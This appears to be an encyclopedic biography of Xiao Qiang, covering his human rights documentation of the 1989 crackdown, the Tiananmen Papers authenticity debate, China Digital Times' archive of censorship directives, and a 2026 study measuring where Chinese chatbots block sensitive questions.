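# Xiao Qiang: from physics and human rights work to research on digital authoritarianism

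## From physics to Human Rights in China, 1979 to 2002

Xiao Qiang (born 1961) is a Chinese-born human rights activist and researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, where he studies how the Chinese government controls the internet. Much of his work concerns the Great Firewall, the state's system for monitoring internet traffic and blocking foreign sites. His wider subject is digital authoritarianism, an authoritarian government's use of digital technology to watch, censor and steer its population. Xiao trained as a physicist but gave up physics after the Chinese army killed protesters in Beijing in June 1989. He then spent more than a decade documenting political imprisonment in China, mostly from New York, before turning to this research.

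### Physics and Fang Lizhi

Most of the detail about Xiao's early life comes from Xiao himself, mainly from a podcast interview by Magistad (2024), in *Tiananmen Remembered*. He spent six years of his childhood in a Liaoning village that had about 30 families and no school, because the authorities had sent his parents to the countryside. After Mao Zedong died in 1976, he taught himself mathematics and physics from whatever books he could find and did well in the new school competitions. In 1979 he went straight from high school to the University of Science and Technology of China in Hefei.

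The strongest influence on him there was Fang Lizhi, an astrophysicist who later became the university's vice-president and who publicly argued for freedom of thought and expression. Xiao calls him China's Sakharov, after the Soviet physicist and dissident, but says Fang's politics did not yet move him to act. As a schoolboy, Xiao had visited Democracy Wall, where Beijing residents pasted up political posters in the late 1970s, and he knew about Wei Jingsheng, the best known of the poster writers. He still "simply wanted to study physics" and get to America.

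Xiao arrived at the University of Notre Dame in Indiana in August 1986 to start a doctorate in astrophysics. About three months later, students at his old university marched for democracy, the protests spread to Beijing and Shanghai, and the Party removed Fang from his post. Xiao knew many of the organizers and thinks he would have joined them if he had still been in Hefei. While in Indiana, he regarded China as his past.

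He held to that at first in 1989 too. The new protests began in April, after the death of Hu Yaobang, a reform-minded Party leader whom Deng Xiaoping had pushed out. Xiao was running a cosmic-ray experiment in the woods, without a television, and came to campus once or twice a week. He told himself to concentrate on his thesis. On 17 May Xiao, then 27, gave in and watched CNN at the student center. He saw enormous crowds of Beijing residents supporting students on hunger strike, and he could not stop crying.

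### The journey of June 1989

Troops opened fire in Beijing on the night of 3 June, and Xiao flew to China on 6 June. He landed in Guangzhou, in the south, but at first could go no further because demonstrators had blocked the railway. On 9 June he watched Deng congratulate the troops on television. In Frontline's 2005 interview *Xiao Qiang*, he recalled that friends begged him in tears to leave the country again.

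He stayed for two months and reached Beijing. He described the trip to Congress in December 1996, at a hearing that the House Committee on International Relations (1998) printed as *Was There a Tiananmen Massacre?* He had carried donations from Chinese students in the United States, found families of the dead and given them the money, and talked to people who had seen the shooting. He also went to Muxidi, the district where the killing started, to look for physical evidence. Somebody had patched the walls, but he saw many bullet marks close to the ground and concluded from their height that the soldiers had aimed at people.

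This account comes largely from Xiao himself. He gave the same outline in 1996, 2005 and 2024. Columbia Journalism Review (2024), which interviewed him, gives the same version and adds that it was his last visit home. He does not name the families in any of these accounts, which is understandable given what they risked, but it leaves outsiders with very little to check. The evidence for the killings themselves goes far beyond his account. At the same hearing, Yang Jianli, who had been on the streets that night, testified that he saw 13 people killed in about half an hour at one spot.

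### Running Human Rights in China

Xiao returned to the United States in August 1989 as a full-time activist and never finished his doctorate. He first took a staff job at the Independent Federation of Chinese Students and Scholars, a student organization based in Washington. In 1991 he became executive director of Human Rights in China, a much smaller group in New York, and held that post until 2002.

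Sources differ on who founded Human Rights in China. The organization says in *About Us* that overseas Chinese students and scientists founded it in March 1989, a month before the protests began. Xiao similarly told Congress that students and scholars in the United States founded it, though his dating ("7½ years ago") suggests the summer. Some online reference entries instead name Han Dongfang, a railway worker who helped lead an independent union in Beijing in spring 1989, as the sole founder. The organization's account is more likely, since Han was in China at the time.

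Sources also differ on who chaired Human Rights in China. Xiao remembers the chairman of the board as Fang Lizhi, who had reached the United States after a year's refuge in the American embassy in Beijing. But Refworld's *Political Dissent*, a 1990s research paper, lists the former political prisoner Liu Qing as chair in 1994, and SourceWatch's wiki page *Human Rights in China* lists him as head of the executive committee in 1995. Fang probably chaired the board and Liu the committee, but they may have held the same post at different times.

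Xiao says the daily work began with information from activists and prisoners' families inside China about who was in prison, where, and for how long. The staff compared it with the cases rights groups already knew about, published what was new, and took it to journalists, foreign governments and the United Nations.

Between 1991 and 1994 an activist named Li Hai compiled the names of 522 "June 4th rioters", people the authorities had punished for confronting the troops, according to *Li Hai's List* (China Change, 2019). In May 1994 Human Rights in China and Human Rights Watch/Asia used his research as the basis for a 60-page report, *The Price of Obscurity in China*. In their press release, *Hundreds of New June Fourth Prisoners Discovered*, the two groups reported that almost 500 previously unknown prisoners were held in just two places, Beijing Prison No. 2 and a labour camp called Qinghe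 Farm. Almost none were students or intellectuals. Most had sentences of between ten years and life, far longer than students usually received.

Rights groups had previously known of only 29 of these people, according to the paper on Refworld. That is surprisingly few for Beijing, which foreign observers watched more closely than anywhere else in China. Xiao explained in the Frontline interview that almost nobody outside was asking about the prisoners because they were neither intellectuals nor known dissidents.

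### What the records could establish

A good list establishes that particular people were in particular prisons, but it is much weaker evidence of how many prisoners there were in total. The 1994 report called the known cases "only the tip of the iceberg" and assumed that thousands of others were in prison elsewhere in the country. That was a reasonable guess given what had just turned up in Beijing, but the list could not confirm it.

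The Independent reported that Asia Watch, later renamed Human Rights Watch/Asia, had collected more than 1,200 names of imprisoned "counter-revolutionaries", while Chinese officials had admitted to holding 3,317. Asia Watch's list therefore covered a little over a third of the official figure, which left out people the police had sent to labour camps without trial.

The people listed were also hard to identify. The index to the 1994 report gives its 522 names only in pinyin, the Latin spelling of Chinese, and one pinyin spelling can stand for many names written with different characters. Twenty-five years later, the staff of China Change were still working out who some of these people were. A list of more than 800 prisoners that US Secretary of State James Baker sent to Beijing in 1991 also lacked Chinese characters, and some of its names were incomplete. John Kamm, an American who negotiates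 for prisoners, recalls on the website of his foundation, Dui Hua, that China's foreign ministry answered it anyway. Activists kept making lists largely because even a poor one could force an official reply.

A prisoner's name and sentence don't establish what the prisoner did. Xiao told Frontline that most of those on the 1994 list were "absolutely peaceful", but also that all of them had confronted the troops in one way or another. Both may be true. To judge any single case, a reader would need trial records or witnesses. A 1994 report on the site of Amnesty International (2021) has its own lists for the same two facilities, but without knowing where Amnesty got its names, a reader can't tell whether they came from an independent source.

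The organization's main partner in recording the dead was Ding Zilin, a professor in Beijing. Soldiers shot her 17-year-old son on 3 June 1989. She sought out other bereaved families and by the end of that year had formed a group with them, which took the name Tiananmen Mothers in 2000, according to Human Rights in China. By 1995 she had published the circumstances of more than 60 deaths and 40 permanent injuries, despite repeated detention and harassment.

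The 1996 hearing illustrates how such a file could be used. China's defence minister, Chi Haotian, had just said on a visit to Washington that nobody died on Tiananmen Square. Xiao declined to argue about where the Square ends. Louisa Coan of Amnesty International USA put Ding's report into the record, with names, places and surviving relatives. Sixty documented deaths refute a claim that the army only pushed people. They are little help in judging whether the total was several hundred or several thousand, and Xiao claimed only "hundreds" that day.

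The method failed when nobody could supply a name. Every June, people asked Xiao what had happened to the man who stood in front of a column of tanks on 5 June 1989. He investigated and met impostors, but by 2005 he could say only that he was pessimistic. Coan had been less cautious in 1996, when she called the man Wang Weilin and passed on a second-hand report that the security services had killed him.

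The group hoped its evidence would influence the UN Commission on Human Rights, a body of member governments that met each spring in Geneva and could pass resolutions criticizing a country. Xiao wanted one on China. The day before he testified in Washington, he had been in Brussels discussing the coming session with European officials, and he asked Congress to press for a joint American and European campaign. The effort achieved little. In spring 1998 the Clinton administration dropped its own resolution, citing progress in China, as Nina Shea of the rights group Freedom House complained at a hearing of the U.S. House of Representatives that June. The group had more success with individual complaints. By 2006 it had sent more than 40 cases to the UN Working Group on Arbitrary Detention, a panel of experts whose findings do not bind governments. The panel had decided 13 of them and found the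 detention arbitrary in every one.

The group occasionally obtained leaked official documents, which, if genuine, can show government policy in a way that no number of individual cases can. In January 1995 Human Rights Watch and Human Rights in China (1995) published details of a secret Ministry of Public Security document listing 49 overseas activists under "major control". Exiles had long suspected that the government kept blacklists to stop them going home, and this was the first conclusive document.

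### The Tiananmen Papers

That proviso became a serious problem at the end of the decade. A man using the pseudonym Zhang Liang brought to the United States what he said were internal Party documents on the 1989 crackdown, including minutes of top leaders' meetings. Three Americans prepared them for publication: the political scientist Andrew Nathan, the literary scholar Perry Link and the writer Orville Schell. They spent months questioning Zhang and comparing his material with other evidence, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. *The Tiananmen Papers* came out in January 2001.

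Xiao worked closely with them on whether the papers were real. He told Magistad that he did not translate but took part in reading every document. The papers had no seal or watermark that would have settled the question, so he relied on his familiarity with Party prose, having seen internal documents before because of his family background. This is expert judgement, but anyone who knows the style well enough to recognize it may also be able to imitate it. In *The Tiananmen Papers*, a 2001 essay named after the book, Nathan adds that he edited from a 516-page computer printout of the material Zhang had selected and transcribed. If Xiao read the same printout, he could judge only the wording.

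Nathan defended the book by arguing that tampering with so many interlocking documents would have left contradictions, and he saw none. About twenty of the people named in the book, by then living in the West, had confirmed the passages about themselves. A 1989 statement by Bao Tong, an aide to the deposed Party leader Zhao Ziyang, surfaced after publication and matched the book on six or seven details that had not been public. This is decent evidence for the police and provincial reports, where most of the named people appear, but weaker evidence for the minutes, because the leaders at those meetings had not spoken.

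The minutes are where the critics have concentrated. Chan (2004), in *The Tiananmen Papers Revisited*, called the Chinese edition "part fiction and part documentary history", with top-level meetings stitched together afterwards from sources that were already open or half open. Twenty years later Bao (2024), in *New Evidence on the Authenticity of The Tiananmen Papers*, compared the book with memoirs and documents that had appeared since. Bao Pu, a Hong Kong publisher, found several mismatches:

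- The book puts the decisive meeting of 17 May at Deng's house in the morning. Zhao's memoir and the diary of Li Peng, then premier, both put it in the afternoon.
- In the book the Party elder Bo Yibo attends and speaks at leadership meetings throughout that spring. In a speech of June 1989 Bo said he had been ill for nine months and did not understand all aspects of the situation.
- The book records a formal vote on martial law, with two in favour, two against and one abstaining. Zhao denied that any formal vote took place.

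Politicians' memoirs are self-serving, and one could explain away any single item. The time of the 17 May meeting is the hardest to dismiss, because Zhao and Li were on opposite sides and had no reason to agree on a false hour. Bao concludes that most of the top-level meetings and dialogue are very likely forgeries. He does not blame the American editors, who he says handled the material they had soundly, and he accepts the book's broad account of a divided leadership and a decision by Deng.

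Xiao has not changed his view. In the Magistad interview, published six days after the date on Bao's essay, he called the minutes the most valuable part of the collection and spoke of leaders who said no and leaders who abstained. Zhao's memoir describes much the same split, so Xiao may well be right about the politics, but the minutes are no longer a safe source for it. Veterans of 1989 are still arguing about the papers. The first issue of the magazine 八九一代 ("the 1989 generation"), published in 2026, has an essay by Feng Congde linking the papers to the Party's "united front" work, its effort to win over people outside its ranks.

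### Two verdicts on eleven years

In October 2001 Xiao received a MacArthur Fellowship, an unrestricted grant for people of unusual promise. In its profile of him, *Xiao Qiang* (2001), the foundation describes Human Rights in China as "widely recognized as a source of reliable information about prisoners of conscience" and credits him with making the Tiananmen Mothers' campaign better known inside and outside China. Robert Bernstein, the founder of Human Rights Watch, called the group's people "rock solid sources" in a remark quoted by SourceWatch. Bernstein was not a neutral judge, because Human Rights Watch had published jointly with Human Rights in China. Xiao also served as vice-chair of the steering committee of the World Movement for Democracy, an international network of activists.

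Xiao's own assessment is much bleaker. When Magistad asked him about impact, he brought up the famous prisoners China released into exile in the 1990s, including Wei Jingsheng and the student leader Wang Dan. He had met them at the airport. He called such people hostages of human rights diplomacy and said of their release, "I wouldn't call that a human rights victory." He said the group's work had helped get them out "in a very narrow level". But the Party kept its monopoly on power whatever the activists did, and he would not claim any difference "in the macro level".

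Wei's case supports him. The authorities released Wei in September 1993, after more than fourteen years in prison and a few days before the International Olympic Committee voted on Beijing's bid for the 2000 Games. Human Rights Watch (1994) judged that China timed such releases to manipulate world opinion. The bid failed, the police detained Wei again the following year, and in 1997 the government put him on a plane to the United States. A release on those terms frees a prisoner, but it also removes a critic from the country and requires little of the government.

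A release could still be a victory for the prisoner and the family. Xiao was answering a question about the direction of China, and the foundation's praise does not contradict his answer because it concerns the quality and reach of the information. He does think that making the world more aware of China's record had some long-term effect on Chinese society. Nobody can say how much, because we can't know how China would have changed without the campaigns.

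Xiao left Human Rights in China in 2002. That spring he was a visiting fellow at the Santa Fe Institute, a complex-systems research centre in New Mexico, according to Track Two's biography *Xiao Qiang*. He then moved to Berkeley, where in 2003 he founded China Digital Times, a bilingual website that saves, translates and explains material censored in China.

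## China Digital Times and the record of online censorship

### From class project to archive

Xiao had a MacArthur grant of $500,000 over five years and was looking for a way to use it. His friend Orville Schell, one of the three Americans behind *The Tiananmen Papers*, was then dean of Berkeley's journalism school and persuaded him to come to the campus. Xiao started a class there called "Building a Blog in China", and in autumn 2003 the class project became China Digital Times. Most of this comes from *China Digital Times fights guerrilla war against censorship*, a friendly profile by the US-funded broadcaster Radio Free Asia. According to the profile, Xiao wanted to document the contest between censors and internet users and to give the users a larger audience.

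The first version of China Digital Times was mostly a news digest. Asia WWW Monitor's *China Digital News (CDN)* (2005), a directory entry, lists two earlier names, China NetXing and China Digital News, and quotes a September 2003 mission statement that promises a "news aggregator, public forum and on-line resource center". Posts were short notes with a link to the original source. One from October 2003 relayed a report that Chinese e-commerce sites were growing. In *The Rising Tide of Internet Opinion in China* (2004), Xiao was hopeful about the internet's effect on China.

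In 2010 the staff added a Chinese site to gather material that censors had deleted or blocked, according to the site's own history on ChinaFile's *China Digital Times*. They translate some of it for the English site. The Chinese site made the project much more of an archive, because readers might not find the material anywhere else.

In 2011, China Digital Times was run by the Counter-Power Lab, Xiao's research group at Berkeley's School of Information, according to Taipei Times (2011). A separate nonprofit has since taken over. When Radio Free Asia profiled the site, it had six people working from a bungalow in Berkeley and between 250,000 and 500,000 readers a month. The Great Firewall blocks both language versions, so readers in mainland China need software to get around it.

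### What the staff collect

The best-known collection consists of censorship directives, official orders telling Chinese media or websites what to delete, play down or promote. Chinese journalists and bloggers often call these "Directives from the Ministry of Truth", after the propaganda ministry in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, and China Digital Times uses the name too.

Many of the orders promote coverage instead of banning it. One from November 2012 required all media to run the state news agency's report on a Politburo study session, prominently and with the headline unchanged. Another, which China Digital Times (2022) published after a wave of protests, listed articles for editors to spread, including one that blamed the unrest on "foreign forces". Perry Link, who worked on *The Tiananmen Papers*, described the censors' standard phrases in ChinaFile's *Censoring the News Before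 It Happens* (2013). The harshest is "completely and immediately delete". A milder one, "first censor, then publish", lets a story run after cuts.

Xiao told Radio Free Asia that government webmasters who resent their work regularly leak orders to him. He said he once came across a server folder named "Saved for Evidence" that held as many as 800 directives. Another leak contained more than 2,700 emails from a local propaganda office, with directories of the "internet commentators" who post on the government's behalf.

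The staff also publish lists of blocked words. In 2011 they obtained a list of keywords relating to the artist Ai Weiwei, who had just come out of jail. It included "Ai", "Wei", "fatty" and the word for "future" (未來), which shares a character with his given name (未未). Blocking the word for "future" must have caught many posts that had nothing to do with Ai.

Users respond to blocked words by inventing substitutes, which the site collects in its Grass-Mud Horse Lexicon. China Digital Times (2016) calls them the vocabulary of an online "resistance discourse" that mocks official language. The lexicon's name is a pun. "Grass-mud horse" (*cǎo ní mǎ*) sounds almost the same in Chinese as *cào nǐ mā*, an obscene insult about the listener's mother, but it is written with different characters, so a filter looking for the insult misses it. Chinese users turned the horse into one of ten imaginary "mythical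 creatures" in a hoax on the online encyclopedia of the search company Baidu. By the time of the Radio Free Asia profile, the lexicon listed 264 terms for the Tiananmen killings alone. This is good evidence of the effort people put into evading the filters, but it doesn't show how many people used or understood any one term.

The last big collection consists of deleted posts, which the site labels "404" after the error code for a missing web page. Some are official notices. One October, the police in Shihezi, a city in Xinjiang, announced on the social network Weibo that residents must hand in their passports for an "annual review" and that the police would keep them afterwards. The notice disappeared almost at once, but the site had saved a copy. In one respect, such a notice is better evidence than a leaked order, because the police published it themselves.

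The staff also translate posts that are still online but may be removed. *Translation: Women's Federation Pressures Feminist Blogger Through Father* (2026), published on 22 November, is an account by a feminist blogger who writes on the messaging app WeChat as Elephant's Foot Vase. Officials had summoned the blogger's father twice, in April and later in the year. They said a ministry had made the account a "priority control target" and had passed the notice down through province, city and county to the district. At the second meeting, the Women's Federation, an official body, had a printed table of the blogger's posts, including one with 60 views, that listed the views, likes, comments and tips for each.

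The staff reproduced a picture of the table, translated it row by row and linked some entries to background on the events. The story about the ministry is second-hand, since officials told the father, who then told the blogger. The table is firmer evidence, and it suggests that somebody was keeping count of the readers of a very small account.

### One order, from censor to archive

On 30 December 2019 Li Wenliang, an eye doctor in Wuhan, warned friends online about a new virus. The police made him sign a confession that he had spread rumours. He then caught the virus. On 6 February 2020, at about 9:30 p.m., Chinese news outlets reported that he had died. Within two hours the topic had 540 million views on Weibo, according to figures from the Hong Kong outlet The Initium cited in Global Voices' *Coronavirus death of whistleblower Li Wenliang sets Chinese social media on fire* (2020). Leading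 outlets then withdrew their posts, and the topic dropped out of Weibo's search rankings. After midnight the hospital said its doctors were still trying to save him.

China Digital Times' *Minitrue Diary, February 6, 2020* (2020) contains an order from that day. The order limited news sites to standard sources, banned pop-up alerts and commentary, and required them to "gradually withdraw the topic from Hot Search lists".

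The order leaked almost immediately. Global Voices found the Chinese text circulating in chat rooms, and China Digital Times published it on 6 February. If that date is in California time, publication could have been as late as 4 p.m. on 7 February in Beijing. Foreign outlets picked it up from there, including Vice in *China Is Erasing Tributes to Coronavirus Whistleblower Doctor Li Wenliang*. The leak also caused trouble for the censors. ProPublica's *Leaked Documents Show How China's Army of Paid Internet Trolls Helped Censor the Coronavirus* describes how a gag order got onto Weibo and made people angrier, after which officials had little choice but to allow some public grief.

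Later in 2020 China Digital Times acquired a second collection of directives, which it attributes to central Party authorities, and found the same order in it. A hacker group gave ProPublica and The New York Times another set, with more than 3,200 directives and 1,800 other files from the Hangzhou office of China's internet regulator. This set included instructions about Li with the same points on alerts and trending topics, and some of its files matched ones that China Digital Times had obtained separately. The order is therefore very likely genuine, although outsiders can't tell whether the two later sets came from the same leak.

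The second collection also includes an order from the same date that forbade any report of Li's death. The two orders conflict, so presumably they went to different recipients or one replaced the other, but the site doesn't list recipients or times.

### The limits of leaks and saved posts

A censorship order doesn't prove that the media obeyed it. On 7 February the authorities told the media not to use the concept of a "whistleblower" in any report, according to China Digital Times (2020). The next day Southern Metropolis Daily, a commercial paper in Guangzhou, used the word in the cover headline of its special report about Li, and Yangcheng Evening News also used it in a headline. Both examples come from *The Li Wenliang Storm* (2020), China Media Project's survey of newspapers from 7 to 9 February. All but three provincial Party papers reported Li's death in some form.

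The editors may have defied the ban, or it may not have reached them. China Media Project gives another explanation, that journalists briefly had cover to write about Li after the national anti-corruption agency announced, on the afternoon of 7 February, an inquiry into complaints about his case. Weibo seems more obedient, since the topic did disappear from its rankings, but outsiders don't know what time the order went out, so Weibo may have acted before it.

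China Digital Times acknowledges some weaknesses in the leaked directives it publishes. Officials sometimes give orders by phone or in person, so the published wording may not be exact. The date listed may be when the order leaked, and an order may apply only to one region or one type of outlet. To protect its sources, the site often withholds who issued an order and how it leaked, so outsiders cannot repeat its checks.

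In a 2012 note, China Digital Times editors said they had compared leaked orders with official media reports to confirm that outlets had carried them out. This is a sensible way to catch forgeries, but a genuine order that every outlet ignored would be more likely to fail the test. The collection therefore probably overstates how often outlets obey, and it is not a sound basis for estimating a rate of compliance.

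Tai (2014), in *China's Media Censorship*, analysed 1,403 directives from between March 2007 and April 2013, all taken from China Digital Times. More than thirty authorities issued them, with central bodies responsible for 80 per cent. Over the period, the share of directives that banned a story fell and the share that gave instructions on how to cover it rose. Tai also found that online news regulators were more likely to impose bans than print and television regulators, and that provincial officials tried to suppress bad news about their own provinces.

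Tai acknowledges that the sample leans towards central orders and topics that were already popular, and that journalists may prefer to leak the orders they find most unreasonable. Tai therefore treats the results as an upper bound on how coercive the system was. This accounts for a constant bias, but a bias that changed over time could also explain the shift from bans to guidance. If early leakers passed on mainly the outrageous bans and later ones also passed on routine instructions, the share of bans would have fallen without any change in policy. Tai's finding is plausible and fits what other scholars had observed, but the directives alone can't rule out this other explanation.

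One way to reduce the problem is to compare the orders with what newspapers printed. *The decade-long growth of government-authored news media in China under Xi Jinping* (2025) did this on a large scale. According to *Speaking with One Voice*, a summary from SCCEI, a Stanford research centre, the researchers used over 1,000 directives from China Digital Times to help trace government scripts in more than 11 million articles from 46 newspapers between 2012 and 2022. The paper reports that the government used such scripts to shape, constrain and delay news about Covid-19. The method suits orders to print something, because the same text then appears in many newspapers. Obedience to an order to print nothing is much harder to detect.

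The collection of deleted posts is also incomplete. A platform's filter may stop a post before anyone sees it, or a censor may remove it before the staff can copy it. Self-censorship also keeps some things from being written. Journalists told Tai that it makes an order unnecessary mainly when local media ignore a local protest, so such protests are likely to be missing from both the posts and the directives. A small team also chooses what to keep. The archive can prove that a particular text existed and later disappeared, but it can't show what share of Chinese posts the censors delete. A disappearance also doesn't show who was responsible, since users sometimes remove their own posts and platforms act without waiting for orders.

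### American money

Xiao's projects have relied partly on US government money. In 2011 the funders of China Digital Times included the MacArthur Foundation, the Open Society Institute and the National Endowment for Democracy, a US nonprofit that gets almost all its money from Congress and gives grants to democracy and rights groups abroad and in exile. The State Department has funded the Counter-Power Lab.

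China-focused groups in general came to depend on US government money because private donors withdrew. According to The Diplomat's *Funding Freedom in China* (2025), the Ford Foundation had a large programme on civil society and legal reform in China in the 1990s but moved away from rights work. The Open Society Foundations later reorganized around themes and did not concentrate on closed societies such as China.

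In January 2025 the Trump administration froze foreign aid, including the State Department's human rights grants for China. It later restored some of these grants, according to ChinaFile's *Chinese Activists Are in Shock over Cuts to U.S. Human Rights Programs*. In February the Treasury also stopped paying the National Endowment for Democracy, The Wire China reported. The endowment objected in its *Statement on NED's Funding Disruption and Program Suspensions* that Congress directly appropriates 95 per cent of its funding and that the foreign aid freeze did not cover this money, but it still had to suspend support for nearly 2,000 partners.

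David Pierson and Berry Wang reported in The New York Times on 14 February 2025 that the endowment had told several China groups their grants were on hold indefinitely, according to a summary in DW's *马斯克政府效率部切断资金* ("Musk's government efficiency department cuts off funds"). Xiao said the suspension had "severely disrupted" China Digital Times. China Labor Watch, which investigates factories, was in worse trouble. It depended on US money for about 90 per cent of its budget and furloughed seven people, some of whom risked deportation to China, according to Laurie Chen of Reuters.

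China Digital Times was still publishing in November 2026. It asks readers for donations and earns commission on Amazon purchases. It is unclear whether the endowment has resumed its grants. The rights researcher Yaqiu Wang wrote about the wider field in *To Ensure a More Sustainable Future* (ChinaFile, March 2026). She said that most programmes of the State Department's human rights bureau had ended and that the American pullback would probably last.

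Beijing regards this kind of funding as foreign interference. It has long accused Washington of using the endowment and the US aid agency to stir up "colour revolutions", popular uprisings that bring down governments. Chen reported that Chinese state television ran a segment called "USAID: Aid as a pretext for interference" during the freeze.

In a 2025 speech printed in the National Endowment for Democracy's *China Digital Times*, Xiao credited the work to "countless netizens inside the Great Firewall" who speak, document and share. This is a fair account of the contents, since Chinese officials wrote the directives and Chinese users wrote the posts. An American grant doesn't make a genuine order false. But Beijing is right that the United States has its own reasons for paying. In its statement on the freeze, the endowment argued that its work makes America "safer, more secure, and more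 competitive". Funding could also influence which posts the staff choose to translate, and someone who reads only the English site couldn't tell.

Wang wants rights groups to give up US government money, and not only because of the cuts. She argues that the money exposes activists to the charge of serving a foreign agenda, and that some victims of abuses have felt "exploited" or "paraded" by American politicians. She also thinks Washington's own rights record, at home and abroad, has made it a liability as a sponsor. She would rather the groups turn to private foundations and the Chinese diaspora. In ChinaFile's *How to Be Chinese and Progressive in 2026*, she describes her ideal donors as a well-paid Chinese couple working at Google and Facebook.

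Wang makes a strong case on principle, but the money may not be available. She concedes that companies fear losing access to the Chinese market and that people in the diaspora fear informants, and she says nobody has systematically tried to raise funds this way. Li Qiang, the founder of China Labor Watch, believes the cuts mainly helped Beijing in the short term. He told The Christian Science Monitor, in *China eyes opportunities as US scales back humanitarian aid*, that the United States was "battling itself".

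In 2015 Foreign Policy magazine included Xiao in its Pacific Power Index, a list of 50 people shaping relations between the United States and China, "for taking on China's Great Firewall of censorship", according to his biography at Forum 2000. The endowment gave its 2025 Democracy Award to China Digital Times, alongside the Uyghur activist Rushan Abbas and her Campaign for Uyghurs. The award is a replica of the Goddess of Democracy, the statue that students put up in Tiananmen Square in 1989. In its citation the endowment calls the site "the world's foremost source" on how Chinese citizens get round online control. The endowment had helped to fund the site, so the award is not an independent assessment of it.

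## Research at Berkeley: measuring censorship from the Great Firewall to chatbots

At Berkeley, Xiao studies the systems that remove posts like those in the China Digital Times archive. Researchers in this field send test messages through a censorship system and record what happens to each one.

### Posts and teaching

Xiao first taught at Berkeley in the Graduate School of Journalism, where his subjects from 2003 to 2009 were China reporting and human rights, according to an undated biography by Track Two. The biography next lists him as a research scientist at the School of Information. It also lists him as the teacher of a class on digital activism and the head of the Counter-Power Lab, an interdisciplinary group of faculty and students who study technology for the free flow of information online.

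Another biography, on the booking site of Esalen, a retreat centre in California, instead says he teaches at both schools. It is also undated, so it may be older, or he may have returned to teaching journalism after 2009. Some biographies call him an adjunct professor. *萧强：民主与专制新冷战开打 “AI柔术”思维对抗庞大国家机器* (July 2026), a Radio Free Asia interview in Chinese, describes him as a researcher at the School of Information. "Research scientist" is therefore the safer title, though none of these is an official Berkeley source and he could have held both posts.

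In 2019 Xiao and three co-authors published a paper on Geneva, a project led from the University of Maryland that automated part of the research into how national censorship systems behave.

### The chatbot study

*Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, presented at a computer security conference in San Diego in February 2026, examines five Chinese chatbots. Xiao is the third of its four authors. The first two, Anna Ablove and Shreyas Chandrashekaran, contributed equally, and both they and the last author, Roya Ensafi, are at the University of Michigan. The paper doesn't describe Xiao's role, but he may have been one of the three unnamed experts on Chinese information controls who helped choose the questions.

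Chatbots run on large language models (the "LLM" of the title), AI systems that are trained on large amounts of text and can write, answer questions and classify text. Chinese rules issued in 2023 require such services, when offered to the public, to "uphold the core socialist values". That July the authorities reportedly ordered two services to close for not meeting the legal requirements.

A company can try to comply by training its model to decline certain questions or give the official answer, an approach called alignment. But alignment is unreliable, because the training text is too large for anyone to remove everything forbidden, and a model words its answers differently each time and sometimes makes things up. Even an innocent question can therefore produce a forbidden answer. Companies such as Baidu and ByteDance had already spent years filtering what users search for and post. The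 researchers wanted to know whether these companies had put similar filters around their chatbots.

They wrote 80 questions on sensitive subjects and put each in English, Simplified Chinese (used in mainland China) and Traditional Chinese (used in Taiwan and Hong Kong), for a total of 240 queries. Between 9 and 16 March 2025, a program ran each query five times on each service, or 6,000 tests in all, typing it character by character into the service's web page in a new conversation each time. During the tests, they decrypted the traffic between their browser and each company's server so they could compare what the server sent with what a user would have seen on the screen.

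### Where the services block

Input blocking stops a conversation as soon as the question arrives, before the service has searched the web or the model has written anything. Alibaba's Qwen displays a content warning. DeepSeek shows a bland refusal with no warning, so a user can't tell whether a filter stopped the question or the model declined to answer it.

If the question isn't blocked, the service may search the web. Baidu-Chat sometimes stops before any results come back. Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek and Kimi (a chatbot from the start-up Moonshot AI) sometimes stop after the results have reached the user's computer. Kimi did this 121 times.

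The searches also returned sites that the Great Firewall blocks, including Wikipedia, The New York Times and China Digital Times itself. Results from these sites didn't always lead to a blocked answer. When China Digital Times was among the results, Qwen blocked 1 of 20 answers and DeepSeek blocked 7 of 11.

Output blocking happens last, while the model is writing or just after it finishes. On Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi, the user may see an answer begin to appear and then be replaced by an error message. Baidu-Chat's server sends the whole answer, but the page displays only a small part of it. In an example from a conference slide by Ablove and colleagues, the server sent several paragraphs about the Cultural Revolution, but the user saw only one sentence about China's move "from agricultural civilization to industrial civilization".

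The services differed greatly in how much they blocked. The table shows how many of the 80 queries in each language each service blocked in at least one of the five tests.

| Service | Company | English | Simplified Chinese | Traditional Chinese | Total of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | Baidu | 59 | 61 | 66 | 186 |
| Kimi | Moonshot AI | 37 | 39 | 41 | 117 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | 28 | 30 | 30 | 88 |
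| Qwen | Alibaba | 16 | 24 | 22 | 62 |
| Doubao | ByteDance | 3 | 5 | 6 | 14 |

Baidu-Chat blocked 78 per cent of the queries at least once, but it blocked them in only 504 of its 1,200 tests, or 42 per cent. DeepSeek blocked 37 per cent of the queries at least once, and blocked them in 19 per cent of its tests. A user whose sensitive question was blocked could often have got an answer by asking again.

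When Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi or Doubao blocked a query at the input stage, it did so in all five tests. In both forms of Chinese, all four blocked "What happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989?" and a question about the meaning of "May 35th", a coded way of writing 4 June. Output blocking was far less consistent. Of 349 queries blocked at the output stage (apparently counting a query once for each service that blocked it), only 29 were blocked in all five tests.

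The difference is understandable because an input filter checks the same words every time, while an output filter checks a new answer that contains something forbidden partly by chance. This explanation also fits exceptions such as Baidu-Chat's regular blocking of its answers about tension between the United States and China, which tend to mention the South China Sea.

Some of the paper's smaller figures are inconsistent. Its breakdown of the 29 queries by service adds up to 32. It reports that Baidu-Chat's output blocks involved 82 queries. Adding every query that Baidu-Chat stopped at another stage brings the total to no more than 121, but the main table lists 186. The data is public, so anyone can recount. These discrepancies are too small to affect the wide gap between consistent input blocking and erratic output blocking.

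### "Who is the leader of China?"

In one of the paper's examples, the authors asked Qwen who the leader of China is. The question passed the input filter, and the model wrote two sentences naming Xi Jinping, giving his title of president and explaining that his influence comes from his position in the Communist Party. The server sent the complete answer to the browser. The page then replaced it with a message about "an issue connecting to Qwen2.5-Max" and a warning that the output might contain inappropriate content.

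The answer was correct, and any Chinese newspaper could have printed it. The authors think Xi's name alone most likely set off the filter, which would explain why DeepSeek blocked its own answers to this question so regularly. Kimi went further and blocked the question itself in Simplified Chinese, though not in Traditional.

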